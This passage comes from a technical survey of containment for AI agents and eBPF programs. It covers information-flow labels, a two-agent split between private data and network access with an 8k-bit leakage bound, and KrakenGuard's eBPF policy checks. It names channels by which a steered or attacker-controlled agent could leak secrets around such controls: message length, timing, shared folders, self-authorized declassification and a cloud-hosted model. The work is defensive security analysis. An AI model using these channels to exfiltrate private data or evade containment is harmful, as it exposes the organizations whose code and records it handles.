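Someone has to write the policy that an information-flow check enforces. In an office, that means deciding who may learn what each kind of record contains, and revising those decisions whenever someone adds a data source or changes jobs. Isolation also needs a policy, but often a much shorter one, such as "no network". Isolation is also easier to test. BeyondTrust found the gap in AgentCore by trying to reach the outside from inside the sandbox, whereas testing a flow policy requires knowing which flows are wrong.

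*L3M* includes a design for tracking information that shows how false alarms arise even with simple accounting. The developers have not yet built it. Each piece of data would carry a label for its kind, such as payroll or personal data. For each kind, L3M would count the bytes an agent has read and the bytes it has sent since it first read any. The agent can't have leaked more of that kind than it read, or more than it sent, so

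leak ≤ min(bytes read, bytes sent)

An agent that reads 64 secret bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests could have leaked at most min(64, 100) = 64 bytes. This bound is the same even if both requests were about the weather, because L3M can't detect how the model used the secret. If the agent had also read 64 bytes of personal data, both requests would also count in full toward the bound for personal data.

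The counts never go down, so an agent that keeps reading payroll data and sending requests will eventually reach any fixed limit, even if it leaks nothing. Data from a source the policy doesn't mention is treated as non-public, which is the safe choice but creates more false alarms until someone adds a rule.

The design also has no way to lower a label, which is called declassification. If the payroll program calculated the company's total salary bill and the agent published it, L3M would count the total as a possible leak of payroll data. A system that allows such releases needs someone to authorize them, and FLOWSH completed far fewer office tasks when nobody was available to do so. An attacker who steers an agent can also authorize releases if the agent is allowed to authorize them itself.

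Given these drawbacks, an operator might reasonably prefer isolation wherever the work permits it. Tasks that need both private data and internet access are the difficult ones.

### One agent with the data and another with the network

*L3M* proposes dividing such a task between two agents. In its example, a company has private source code and wants to use recent research. The private agent can read the code but has no network access. The researcher agent can search a few indexes of papers but can't read anything in the project. They communicate only by messages. The private agent asks the researcher to "find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", and the researcher searches, reads and sends back a summary.

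If one agent could both read the source code and send data to the internet, every byte it sent could carry some of the code. If only the private agent can read the code and only the researcher can use the internet, the code can reach the researcher only through the private agent's messages, and the size of those messages limits how much can get out.

To derive the limit, let S be the private source code, M everything the private agent sends to the researcher, and E everything the researcher sends to the outside world. Let Z be the public material that both sides may use. The quantity I(S; E | Z) is the average amount, in bits, that an outsider who knows Z learns about S from E. If M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

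I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

The first step uses the data-processing inequality, the standard result that processing a message can't add information about its source. The researcher's only information about S comes from M, so its traffic can't reveal more about S than M does.

In the second step, H(M | Z) is the entropy of the message M given Z, which measures how uncertain someone who knows only Z is about M. The information M carries about S equals this uncertainty minus the uncertainty about M that would remain if S were also known. That remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so M can't carry more information about S than H(M | Z).

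The last step is to count the possible messages. A byte has 8 bits, so there are 2⁸ᵏ different messages of k bytes. Entropy is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals log₂(2⁸ᵏ) = 8k bits.

For k = 32, the limit is 8 × 32 = 256 bits, however many requests the researcher sends. The limit holds even if an attacker controls both agents, as long as they can communicate only through M.

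| What the private agent sends | Number of possibilities | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| one of 4 fixed answers | 4 | 2 bits |
| one of 256 options | 256 | 8 bits |
| one 32-byte message | 2²⁵⁶ | 256 bits |
| ten 32-byte messages | 2²⁵⁶⁰ | 2,560 bits |

Whether 256 bits is a small leak depends on the secret. It is a negligible part of a large body of source code, but it can hold a common type of encryption key, or the pay grades of 32 employees at one byte each. The limit is also too low for some ordinary sentences. The example question has 49 characters, so the limit would have to rise to at least 49 bytes, or 392 bits, to allow it.

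For small secrets, the private agent can send a choice instead of a message. For instance, the researcher offers a numbered list of papers, and the private agent replies with a number. Choosing among N options reveals at most log₂ N bits, however much private data the agent read before it chose. The options must not contain anything derived from the secret, because that content would add to the leak.

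The limit rests on several assumptions:

- The researcher gets information about S only through M. A shared folder would break this assumption, as would a copy of the code in one of the researcher's indexes.
- M covers the whole exchange, not one message at a time.
- The length is fixed, with padding if necessary. Otherwise the private agent could convey something by how long its message is.
- The timing and number of messages reveal nothing, or the calculation counts them as part of M.

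L3M's permissions can set up the two agents, but they don't ensure that these assumptions hold, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on k. L3M also treats the model provider as trusted. The private agent's model may run in the cloud, so source code may leave the company's machines even though "no network" prevents the agent from contacting other addresses. The limit also doesn't cover what the private agent tells its user, who might paste the answer somewhere public.

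L3M uses a similar separation when it builds software in containers. The first stage downloads the necessary libraries without access to the private code. Later stages can read the code but have no network access. If a library is missing, the build fails, because reconnecting at that point would allow code that has read private data to send it over the network.

This separation is a crude form of information-flow control. It labels whole agents and build stages as private or public and allows very little to pass between the two. An operator no longer has to track each value inside the private agent, but still has to decide what that agent may send. L3M does not require this separation, and will accept a single agent with both the source code and unrestricted internet access.

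### Limits on eBPF programs with KrakenGuard

An eBPF program can't be isolated in a separate virtual machine, because it is meant to work inside the host's kernel. The closest alternative is to give it a narrow set of permissions, which Linux doesn't provide. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing permissions as close to all-or-nothing. A process with `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON` can load any tracing program and observe every other process on the machine.

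KrakenGuard puts a trusted manager between applications and the kernel. An unprivileged application sends its eBPF program to the manager, which loads it only if it complies with that application's policy. The policy can specify which helpers the program may call, which maps it may use, which parts of a network packet it may read or change, and which values it may return. Some rules can depend on what the program has already done. KrakenGuard checks compliance by using symbolic execution to follow every path the program could take. This commonly takes less than 30 seconds, which is far longer than BPFflow's check, but it happens only when a program loads.

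Other systems also try to narrow eBPF permissions, but less precisely. Linux's BPF token lets an administrator delegate part of eBPF to an application, but it can restrict only the types of programs and maps, not access to a particular map. CapBits, a research system, can restrict individual helpers but checks them at run time, which slows programs that use eBPF heavily.

KrakenGuard also compares programs with each other to check that they can't interfere, for instance by accessing the same memory. Patel and colleagues use this to let several customers run packet-processing programs directly on a shared machine's network interface. The usual alternative, giving each customer a virtual interface, reduced throughput by more than 40% in their test of a simple server. If each program can reach only its own customer's packets and maps, it has no other customer's secrets to leak, so the isolation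 argument applies even inside the kernel.

The argument is harder to apply to a tracing tool, which has to read other processes' data and send it to user space. KrakenGuard can stop such a tool from reading unrelated data or writing to another program's map. But as with L3M's sealed programs, permission to read one thing and write to another doesn't control which values pass between them. An administrator could use a conditional rule to block all output after a sensitive read, but that would also block the tool's intended output.
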